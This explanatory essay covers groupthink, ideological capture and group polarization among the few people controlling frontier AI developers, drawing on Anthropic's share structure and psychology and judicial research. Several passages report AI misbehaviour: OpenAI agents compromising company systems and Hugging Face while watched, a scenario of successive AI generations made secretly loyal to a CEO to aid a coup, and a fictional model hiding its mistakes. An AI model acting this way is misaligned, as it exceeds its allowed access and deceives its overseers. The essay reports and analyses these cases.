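# Groupthink and ideological capture in the small groups that would control powerful AI

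## Who would control powerful AI, and what would it mean for an ideology to capture them?

A few companies, known in AI policy as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI systems. In each one, a small number of people decide what to build, how quickly, and with what precautions. Several of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. If they succeed, a decision by half a dozen people could affect almost everyone, so it matters how those people form their beliefs.

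"Leadership group" here means the few people whose agreement settles what a frontier developer or a government does with AI. Two worries about such groups are often confused. One is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's failure to test its plans because its members protect their agreement. The other is ideological capture, in which a group's decisions follow a shared doctrine that evidence and dissent can no longer change. A cabinet with no shared doctrine can still adopt a bad plan through groupthink, and members of a captured group can argue constantly about everything outside their doctrine.

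### The people who decide

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, focuses on the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. For more ordinary decisions, the investors who pay for the computing also matter. The relevant groups are therefore founders and boards, their main investors, and the officials around a head of government.

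Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to disclose who controls it before listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* both describe the five classes of stock its prospectus provides for.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
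|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters, including the directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustee seats, four of them filled in October 2026 | Elects and removes a majority of the board (four of seven seats) |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | The other 49.9% |
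| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic's listing went ahead on 19 November with the founders' and the trust's powers in place, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, since each has one vote on how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Two might one day be enough, because the share lapses only after fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, and two is a majority of three. Each founder also holds ordinary shares that carry 1.6% of the total vote, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which brings the seven to about 61% when they vote together.

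Under one clause, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders therefore keep their majority only while most of them can agree, which gives each of them a reason to avoid open disagreement.

The trust is the main counterweight on paper, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and that, under the prospectus, it has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous loops (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

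Large investments buy little of this control. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but neither gets an ordinary vote for its Class N shares. Investors have more leverage as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The buyers in a $26 billion private placement alongside the listing included Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell chips or rent out computing.

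Other developers concentrate control differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, contrasts Anthropic's seven with SpaceX, owner of the AI developer xAI, whose listing earlier in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk. Founder control is also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that shares in technology companies with multiple classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Concentrated control is therefore no proof of bad judgement, at least as investors measure it, but share returns are a poor guide to how a company would handle a dangerous system, since most of the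 harm would fall on people who own none of its stock.

Governments, unlike companies that sell shares to the public, don't file a prospectus that shows who controls them. Officials can regulate AI developers and buy from them, and military officials can decide which systems to arm. But the number of officials who must agree on such decisions changes, and outsiders learn of disputes, such as those in the White House over AI, mostly from the press. Government and company leaders also meet directly, as on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump held a meeting on AI at the White House with company heads including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

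### How automation could shrink the circle

For now these few people depend on many others. Engineers run the training, testers look for faults, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist, as some did in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic and stayed, said the company had no plan yet for solving alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend) in a superintelligence.

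If AI systems did the research, there would be fewer such people. Researchers at Forethought point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse orders, and that this limits what a ruler can do. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would not need their consent, and could develop weapons with no human workers to blow the whistle. Later the leader could replace close allies too.

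This could happen without anyone plotting it, because AI labour may become cheaper and faster than skilled engineers, and a company that kept its staff out of principle could fall behind one that did not. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Employees' votes in the share structure would presumably also count for less in a company with few employees.

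Forethought's case consists of scenarios that depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 and involve people who intend to seize power. Less has to happen for a group to make a sincere mistake. The engineers who would refuse to help with a coup might also notice that a plan rests on a false assumption, and automating their work would remove both checks. Automation could instead strengthen oversight if a company used its AI researchers to audit its own decisions, or hired more people to oversee the larger volume of work. But its leaders would have to choose to do that and accept the delay.

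Time also makes a mistake at this stage hard to undo. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that where nobody can reverse a decision, control is possible only before it takes effect. People can be slow to recognise a problem even after seeing signs of it. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's own AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only in a July audit. Between those months, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, even though human staff were watching.

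A mistaken belief could outlast the people who held it. Forethought describes how a chief executive might order one generation of AI systems to make the next secretly loyal to him, and then order that next generation to do the same to its successor. A wrong idea about what is safe or good could pass from one generation to the next in the same way, without secrecy or ill intent, because each generation would check the next against a standard that already contained the error.

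On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Such insulation protects sound judgement from short-sighted investors, but it would also keep wise investors from correcting unsound judgement.

### Four marks of capture

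Outsiders cannot see what a board believes, so a usable definition of ideological capture has to rest on conduct. Four marks are observable, at least in principle:

1. Contrary evidence changes nothing the group does.
2. The group punishes dissent.
3. Leaving the group costs its members dearly.
4. The doctrine favours the people who hold it.

The seven directors of Corvane, an invented company, all believe that somebody will build superintelligence soon and that only Corvane is careful enough to do it well, so Corvane must get there first. Outside testers report that its newest model conceals its own mistakes in one trial out of twenty. The directors reason that a less careful rival would have released such a model without noticing, and they speed up. A year later the testers find no concealment in the next model. The directors conclude that their methods work, and they speed up again. Opposite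 findings have led to the same decision, which is the first sign of ideological capture.

Between the two reports, one director proposes a six-month delay. The chair removes her from the safety committee, and her colleagues stop telling her things. She thinks about resigning, but she would forfeit shares worth more than she has earned in her life, and nearly all her friends work at Corvane. The conviction that started all this also lets the directors see their own wealth and authority as a public service.

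Some of these marks are weaker evidence of capture than others. The fourth fits almost every company, since few boards believe the world would be better off without their company, and the third fits most start-ups that pay their people in shares. A group can also show the fourth mark in how it treats power but not in how it treats money. For example, Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share still lets them keep their majority of the votes.

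The first two marks matter most, but even the first must be applied carefully. A board with good reasons for its view should not drop it over one bad test. A fairer check is to ask the directors before the test what result would make them slow down, and then see whether they keep to their answer. Over a longer period, one can count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish this number, and a captured board would have few or no such changes to report. Capture doesn't depend on private opinion, so Corvane's board would still be captured if five of its seven directors doubted the doctrine but none dared to act on the doubt.

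Bribery differs from ideological capture. A Corvane director whom a chip supplier pays to vote for expansion need not believe in it, and his vote changes when the payments stop. If the supplier's representative argues for expansion, that is lobbying, and the directors know whose interest they are hearing and can say no. If the directors misread the testers' report and correct themselves when a second laboratory points out the mistake, that is an ordinary error. These categories can blur in practice, because a lobbyist's argument can become a doctrine once the board has acted on it and grown rich.

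A correct minority view is much harder to tell apart from capture. Suppose Corvane's directors believe, correctly, that the whole industry's safety tests are worthless. From outside, they would still look stubborn, a little cultish, and self-serving. The difference lies in how the group treats evidence and its own dissenters, not in how far its views are from the consensus. By that test, a captured board can still be right by luck, and an open-minded one can be wrong.

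A belief's origin doesn't make it false either. If the directors took their conviction from a book that a large shareholder had commissioned to flatter them, the conviction might still be true. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and much criticism of AI leaders' worldviews comes close to it.

The origin of a group's belief does affect how much an outsider should learn from the fact that the group holds it. Say an outsider gives a 30% chance to the claim that some training method is safe. If careful people would endorse the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, their endorsement multiplies the odds by four and raises the outsider's estimate to about 63%. If Corvane's directors would endorse it 95% of the time whether or not it is true, their endorsement leaves the odds unchanged, and the outsider should stay at 30%. It would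 also be a mistake to go below 30% because the directors are captured.

### Three claims

The worry about AI's leadership groups breaks into three claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Few people decide what happens with the most capable AI.
2. Those people are insular, meaning that they hear mainly from one another and from people who already agree with them.
3. Insular groups are easier to win over than the wider public, above all with an engineered ideology, a set of ideas that people or AI systems have deliberately shaped for a chosen audience.

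The facts about voting support the first claim strongly for Anthropic and less firmly elsewhere. In every case, staff, courts and regulators still limit what the few people in control can do.

The evidence on the second is mixed. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. Some of them met more than a decade ago, and two are brother and sister, according to The Straits Times. But the trust's members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the company's directors include the co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. All of them made their careers elsewhere, though a filing can't show whether the founders listen to them.

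The third claim is the least certain, partly because a group that hears mostly from itself may hold on to a bad idea for longer but also be harder for an outsider with a new one to reach. Small groups are also a concern because there are so few people to persuade. Moving a national electorate requires reaching millions of strangers, while moving Anthropic's shareholder vote requires convincing only four people, whose public statements anyone can study first. Persuading those four would be worth a great deal of effort even if they were harder to fool than the average voter.

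## Do close-knit groups really make worse decisions?

Research has given little support to the idea that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Irving Janis, who developed the theory of groupthink at Yale in the early 1970s, thought that the friendlier the members of a policy-making group are with one another, the more likely they are to stop thinking critically. By that theory, the long history shared by Anthropic's seven founders would be a danger. Psychologists have since found much better evidence that groups make bad decisions when the leader states a preference early, or when members talk mostly about what all of them already know.

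### Janis's model

Janis had the idea while teaching a seminar on small groups, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. He had been reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed April 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles, and wondered how John F. Kennedy's very able advisers could have approved it. He compared that decision with other American failures, including the lack of preparation for Pearl Harbor and the escalation in Vietnam, and with two successes.

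Janis's model is a causal chain that starts with the conditions in which a group works. He thought the most important was cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to one another. The others were insulation from outside opinion, a leader who promotes his own preference, and no methodical way of reaching decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research (Esser, 1998), explains that he later added members with the same ideology, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement because it protects their morale. Janis thought they usually do this without noticing. A secure member of a close group has little fear of punishment for speaking up, but may be very reluctant to spoil the group's unity.

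The next link is a set of eight symptoms. Janis, in *Groupthink*, illustrates nearly all of them from the Bay of Pigs:

1. An illusion of invulnerability. Kennedy's circle assumed it could hide the American role in the invasion, and went on assuming so after the news began to leak.
2. Rationalisation. The best example here is from Vietnam. In 1964 some officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring the North to peace talks. When somebody asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that four more weeks would certainly do it.
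3. Belief in the group's own morality. Senator William Fulbright told Kennedy's group about his misgivings, and the president went on to the next agenda item without asking for reactions.
4. Stereotypes of the enemy. The group believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Fidel Castro's air force in one surprise attack.
5. Pressure on doubters. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it.
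6. Self-censorship. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then a White House adviser, objected strongly in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings.
7. An illusion of unanimity. Members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely differing assumptions about the plan.
8. Mindguards, members who shield the group from unwelcome information. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that he shouldn't push it any further.

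Janis thought these symptoms lead to bad procedure. The group discusses only a few options, often two. It doesn't reconsider its favourite after learning of new risks or ask whether the options it rejected could be improved. Members seldom consult their organisation's experts, pay attention mainly to facts that support the plan, and don't prepare for its failure.

His main contrast was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and mostly the same advisers responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade, and the crisis ended without war. Janis credited changes Kennedy had made to how the group worked, and based his recommended remedies partly on them. But if nearly the same people decided badly in 1961 and well eighteen months later, the cohesion he blamed probably doesn't explain the difference.

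### Going back over the same cases

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and anyone who reads about a fiasco looking for eight symptoms of groupthink will probably find a few. Sally Fuller's co-author on an early critique of the theory notes in The Psychologist that Janis relied on case studies and apparently found experiments and surveys sterile.

In 1979 Philip Tetlock looked for less selective evidence by coding the leaders' public statements. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders did during the missile crisis or the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe's economies. Contrary to the theory, they weren't more negative about their opponents. Public statements are a weak guide to private meetings, though, since a president trying to win support for a war has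 good reasons to simplify.

In 1989 Clark McCauley counted how many of eight conditions for groupthink were present in each of Janis's cases. He found five in both the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and the successful blockade of Cuba. The failure at Pearl Harbor had three, and the successful Marshall Plan had four. The groups were cohesive in every case, so cohesion could not predict which ones would fail. The better predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted his preference, and members who resembled one another.

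McCauley also split the missile crisis into two decisions. He classed the advisers' quick agreement that they needed a tough military response as groupthink, but they then debated carefully what form it should take. A group can therefore examine one question well after failing to examine a more basic one.

Tetlock and four colleagues published the most thorough study of historical cases in 1992. Using histories of ten cases, they described each group with a fixed set of statements and compared the result with an ideal pattern of groupthink. Their method sorted Janis's original seven cases as he had, and it also identified groupthink in Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany. Janis had suspected groupthink in the 1975 rescue of the ship Mayaguez and the failed attempt to free the American hostages in Iran, but neither fit the pattern.

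Tetlock's team estimated the causal links in the model and found that agreement-seeking was strongly linked to faulty structure and procedure, but only weakly linked to cohesion and stressful situations. Ten cases are very few for a statistical model of this kind. The method also measures how historians described these groups, and some of those historians may have read Janis.

Janis, with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for defects in how American presidents and their advisers made decisions. Decisions with more defects tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that bad procedure leads to bad results, but leaves open what causes the bad procedure.

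Declassified documents, oral histories and participants' memoirs have since weakened Janis's two best-known examples. They suggest that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam mainly by the political losses they feared. A president who thinks that cancelling an invasion would ruin his reputation can approve a bad plan whether or not his advisers like each other. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes another explanation, that a "runaway norm" took hold among both Kennedy's advisers and Richard Nixon's. That is closer to group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move like-minded people further in the direction they already leaned.

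### Testing the model in the laboratory

To vary how close a group is while holding everything else constant, experimenters have told students that their personalities were compatible, offered a prize to the best group, or compared friends with strangers. Of the seven studies of cohesion that Esser reviewed, two found no effect. In a third, by Carrie Leana, the only significant effect went against the theory, because members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more. The other four gave weak or mixed support.

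Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. But their data suggested that cohesion might worsen decisions in large groups held together by members' liking for each other rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Students who have just been told they are compatible are a poor model for people who founded a company together. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued in 1992 that most of these experiments had not made participants see themselves as a group. In their own experiment, they had members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. They also told some groups that a videotape of a poor performance would be shown to training classes. The close groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did the less close groups under no threat. In a further experiment, groups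 with an excuse for possible failure did better. Closeness may therefore be harmful mainly when the group also has a reputation to protect, which is a narrower claim than Janis's.

The evidence on leaders is more consistent. Four of the five laboratory studies that Esser reviewed supported the theory and the fifth was mixed. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders had learned a directive style proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. Leana found that when a directive leader stated a preferred solution early, the group tended to adopt it even though members privately agreed with it less. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo told the Yale Alumni Magazine that a leader can steer a group by letting his views become known.

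Procedure seems to matter too. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead studied the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean on drug charges. Most of Janis's conditions for groupthink were present, but they found no symptoms of it, which they credited to the jury's methodical way of working.

The full theory is hard to test partly because nobody has a good measure of the symptoms. When 284 people filled in a commercial groupthink questionnaire, the reliability of its eight scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the questions on a scale agreed perfectly. An outsider could therefore learn very little from a board's score for "self-censorship", for instance.

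The symptoms of groupthink may also be common. According to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisioned. If he is right, finding the symptoms in a group that failed doesn't explain the failure, because successful groups would have them too. Suppose members censor themselves on 70% of failing boards and 65% of successful ones. Learning that a board's members censor themselves would then raise the estimated odds that it fails by less than 10%.

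Baron's argument also undercuts the claim that cohesion causes groupthink, since symptoms that appear in loosely connected groups can't depend on close friendship. Janis had conceded that all in-groups may have a mild tendency toward groupthink. But common symptoms can still be harmful, and a committee of strangers would have as much reason to worry about them as a group of old friends.

### Talking about what everyone already knows

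A group can also decide badly without anyone suppressing a doubt. Members usually know different things, and meetings are partly meant to combine that knowledge. To test whether groups do this, psychologists use a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts together favour one option but each member's share favours another.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths and four weaknesses. Candidates B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses, and the rest of each profile was neutral. In one version, the researchers divided the facts about A and B among the members like this:

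| Facts | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's strengths | 2 | 2 others | 2 others | 2 others | 8 |
| A's weaknesses | all 4 | all 4 | all 4 | all 4 | 4 |
| B's strengths | all 4 | all 4 | all 4 | all 4 | 4 |
| B's weaknesses | 1 | 1 other | 1 other | 1 other | 4 |

Each member saw two strengths and four weaknesses in A, and four strengths and one weakness in B, so B looked much better to each of them. The group could discover that A was the better choice only by pooling their facts.

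Stasser and Titus expected discussion to go wrong for two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that favour what they already prefer, and a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. The second reason alone would be enough to make B look better. If each member had a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knew, a fact known to only one member would come up 30% of the time, but a fact known to all four would come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). On average the group would hear about 2.4 of A's strengths and 3 of its weaknesses, against 3 of B's strengths and 1.2 of its weaknesses.

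As the researchers had feared, only 18% of the 38 groups with split facts chose A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups in which every member had all the facts. This happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information. After the discussion, students in the split groups remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, and most of them had already read about those strengths.

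Disagreement did not help in the way Stasser and Titus had hoped. In a second version of the split, they gave half of each group reasons to prefer B and the other half reasons to prefer C, so that members would have something to argue about. Only 12% of these groups chose A. The seven split groups that did choose A all happened to start with at least two members who favoured it. A group can therefore argue over two options and miss a better third one.

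This result has held up far better than the claim about cohesion. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups typically talked longer and spent more of that time on information everyone had, without making better decisions.

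Later experiments have narrowed down the causes. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what they all knew, but the quality of their decisions was affected only by how much they discussed information that only some members had.

Poor motivation can't be the whole explanation either. In one experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups had financial incentives to choose well and still chose the worse option most of the time, mainly because members misremembered facts. Members could correct a colleague's mistake only if they had read the same fact.

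Sharing all the facts isn't enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants their individual information and then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. The participants hardly ever found the best option. Part of the problem is therefore how each person weighs new facts after forming a preference, so a group can need more than better meetings.

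These are mostly experiments on people with no history together and little at stake. The researchers also build the trap on purpose, and nobody knows how often real decisions have this structure. But members of real groups do know different things. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members come from different fields and may concentrate on what all of them can judge.

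### Which of these conditions AI leadership groups show

None of these studies examined the leaders of an AI developer, and the minutes of their meetings aren't available to outsiders. For now, outsiders can only compare the public facts about these groups with the conditions that the research links to poor decisions.

The public record shows leaders making their views known in advance. Dario Amodei's public promise that Anthropic would resist outside pressure, for example, is hard for a colleague to question at the next meeting. At xAI, Elon Musk has so much control that his preferences matter before he enters the room. This is the best-supported warning sign, but the experiments measured what happened in the discussion itself, which the public record doesn't show. A chief executive who publishes his views can still ask everyone else to speak first in private.

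There is only partial evidence that members of these groups draw on the same sources. Anthropic's founders came from the same company, so they probably know many of the same things. The company's trustees and other directors bring different knowledge, but the hidden-profile research suggests that appointing them is not enough. Something that only Ben Bernanke knows about financial panics, for example, is the kind of fact least likely to come up in discussion.

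OpenAI took two months to grasp what its engineers had noticed about its own agents. The company may have failed to pool information, or the engineers may have misread what they saw.

The evidence on whether time pressure worsens group decisions is mixed. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* had groups of three choose between two cholesterol drugs, and those under little time pressure picked the better drug more often than those under a lot. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official report on the Challenger space shuttle disaster and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it, with the ratio rising during the day before the launch. However, time pressure did not predict groupthink in the historical comparisons by McCauley and by Tetlock's team. AI developers race each other, but a race that lasts years leaves time to meet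 again and reconsider a decision, so a single launch date might be more dangerous.

At least one feature of Anthropic's structure looks helpful. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinya Sugimori found in 1993 that groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Anthropic's founders decide by majority how to vote their controlling share, so one or two dissenters can't block a decision and the others have less reason to pressure them to agree.

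Janis wrote mostly about leaders who were anxious about failing. Paul 't Hart, a Dutch political scientist, described a second kind of groupthink, in which a group sees a chance of great success and becomes overconfident. He and his colleagues found in an experiment that groups made less risky decisions when their members expected to be held accountable for them, but they doubted that this would restrain an overconfident group. A company that believes it is about to build superintelligence, and that it is the right company to do so, is more like this second kind of group than like Admiral Kimmel's staff at Pearl Harbor.

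## Why do like-minded groups grow more extreme?

Unlike groupthink, group polarization can make a group overconfident without anyone holding back doubts. Members can all speak honestly and listen fairly, and still end the meeting with a stronger view than they brought to it.

### From risky choices to French politics

James Stoner found an early form of the effect in 1961, as a master's student at MIT. He gave people imaginary dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might pay much better or might fail. They stated the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the riskier choice, first alone and then as a group, after discussing each dilemma and agreeing on an answer. The groups accepted lower chances of success than their members had accepted alone, although research on conformity had suggested that groups pull their members toward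 a cautious average, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*.

Later experiments confirmed that groups can become more daring, an effect called the "risky shift", but also showed that groups whose members start out cautious tend to become more cautious.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in opinions unrelated to risk. They asked French students about Americans and about Charles de Gaulle, who had led France for most of the previous decade. The students began with a favourable view of de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans, and both views became more extreme after discussion.

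Moscovici and Zavalloni concluded that polarization is likely when a topic matters to the people discussing it. An EBSCO overview of the research contrasts their study with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people matched lines by length, a subject few people have strong feelings about. The leaders of an AI developer have usually spent years thinking about AI, so by this reasoning they are prone to polarization.

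### Why discussion pushes people further

One explanation is that members learn new arguments from each other. If most people in a group lean one way, they probably know more arguments for that side than for the other, so most of what they hear will strengthen the view they started with.

Suppose five managers at Corvane, the invented AI company, must decide whether to release a model this month. All five know one argument for release, that a rival is about to launch something similar, and one against, that testing isn't finished. Each also knows another argument for release that the others don't. For instance, the finance manager knows that the revenue would pay for the next model, and the sales manager knows that two large customers are waiting. If every argument counts for one point, each manager starts at +1, with two arguments for and one against.

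Once the managers share everything they know, each has six arguments for release and one against, so all five move to +5 without anyone pressuring them.

Two people who lean the other way now replace two of the five. Both know the same two common arguments. One also knows about a security flaw and starts at −1. The other also knows that the model hides its mistakes and that the tests need only two more weeks, and starts at −2.

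| Group | Positions before | Arguments after sharing | Positions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five who lean toward release | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 6 for, 1 against | +5 each |
| Three who lean toward release, two against | +1, +1, +1, −1, −2 | 4 for, 4 against | 0 each |

The mixed group's average was 0 before the meeting and is still 0 afterwards. The three managers who wanted to release the model are now undecided.

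Real groups share far less than this, as the hidden-profile experiments showed. If each private argument had only a 30% chance of coming up, each of the five original managers would on average hear 1.2 new ones and move from +1 to +2.2, a smaller shift in the same direction.

It makes sense to become more confident after hearing four new reasons. But the managers would be mistaken to treat those reasons as a fair sample of all the reasons that exist, because nobody in the room was likely to know the others.

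The other main explanation is social comparison. People want to look good by their group's standards, and they adjust when they learn where everybody else stands. A manager who thinks of herself as bolder than most may discover that her colleagues are just as bold and take a stronger position to stay ahead of them, even if she hears no arguments for it.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group that contains two opposing camps. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, discussion should drive the camps apart, but if they respond to arguments, discussion should bring the camps together, because each side hears reasons it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and ordinary polarization also occurred but was small by comparison.

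The camps converged less on popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments. AI executives who have debated the dangers of their work for a decade could have heard most of them too, so one new sceptic on a board of such executives might change fewer minds than the Corvane example suggests.

Psychologists disagreed for years about whether arguments alone could explain why groups grow more extreme. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* argues that they can. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron had proposed in 1977 that people shift for social reasons and that the arguments make the shift easier. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined the results of experiments on each mechanism and concluded that both contribute, though arguments tend to have the larger effect.

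Repetition can also make people more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. This helps explain how a group can polarize even when it spends its meetings on what everyone already knows. A chief executive who makes the same case in every interview may become more extreme in the same way.

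### Citizens in Colorado and judges on the bench

In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities meet in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). On all three issues, the groups from mostly liberal Boulder became more liberal and those from mostly conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative.

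Members of each group also came to agree with one another more. These changes appeared even in anonymous statements of opinion, according to *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), so people weren't only changing what they said in front of others. But every group was like-minded, so the experiment can't show how the same discussion would have affected a mixed group.

Judges are a better comparison for a leadership group, since they are experts whose decisions have consequences. Federal appeals courts in the United States assign judges to panels of three at random, which lets researchers measure how colleagues affect a judge's vote. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions and the 14,874 votes behind them. They classed judges by the party of the president who had appointed them. On the issues that divided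 the parties, judges cast liberal votes at these rates:

| The judge's two colleagues | Democratic appointee | Republican appointee |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democratic appointees | 63% | 44% |
| One of each | 51% | 35% |
| Two Republican appointees | 45% | 30% |

A Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees therefore voted much like a Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic ones.

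Across all the cases in the study, panels of three Democratic appointees issued liberal rulings 61% of the time, compared with 50% for panels of two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee. Panels of three Republican appointees issued liberal rulings 34% of the time, compared with 39% for panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee. On the mixed panels, the two judges of the same party could have outvoted the third.

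Group polarization is one possible reason. Sunstein and colleagues think one-sided arguments best explain the behaviour of single-party judicial panels, because busy judges don't always come up with counterarguments themselves.

A panel's makeup could also change how judges vote without making anyone's beliefs more extreme. A dissent takes time to write and rarely changes the result, so an outnumbered judge may go along without being persuaded. A lone judge from the other party can also restrain the majority by threatening to expose a ruling that ignores the law. The largest effects of this kind occur among Democratic majorities in Republican-leaning circuits, where the court's other judges are more likely to side with the dissenter.

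Adding one outsider to a company board could have less effect than adding one to a judicial panel, because a director has less power to expose the majority. A dissenting judge can publish an opinion, which a higher court may read, while a director who loses a vote usually has to keep the discussion confidential.

Colleagues didn't influence judges on every issue. In abortion and death-penalty cases, judges voted differently by party, but their colleagues' party had little effect, probably because the judges already had strong convictions. In criminal appeals, neither the judges' own party nor their colleagues' made much difference. If AI leaders feel as strongly about superintelligence as these judges did about abortion, like-minded colleagues may not make them much more extreme, but a moderate colleague won't make them more moderate either.

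More recent research suggests that politics affects far more cases than Sunstein and colleagues thought. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, analysed about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020. The political make-up of the panel was associated with the outcome in categories that include about 90% of cases. This is evidence that judges' politics matter, but the same association could appear if three partisans on a panel voted their own views without influencing one another.

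Experts may have particular influence over their colleagues. *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals* (Miller and Curry, 2017) found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more consistently with their ideology in that area, and that the judges who sit with them tend to follow. On an AI company's board, the equivalent would be the one or two directors who understand the technology best.

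### When discussion doesn't polarize

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what citizens would think if they had time and good information. Organisers invite a random sample of people and randomly assign them to small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing papers, talk with a moderator present, and question experts who disagree with each other. They fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

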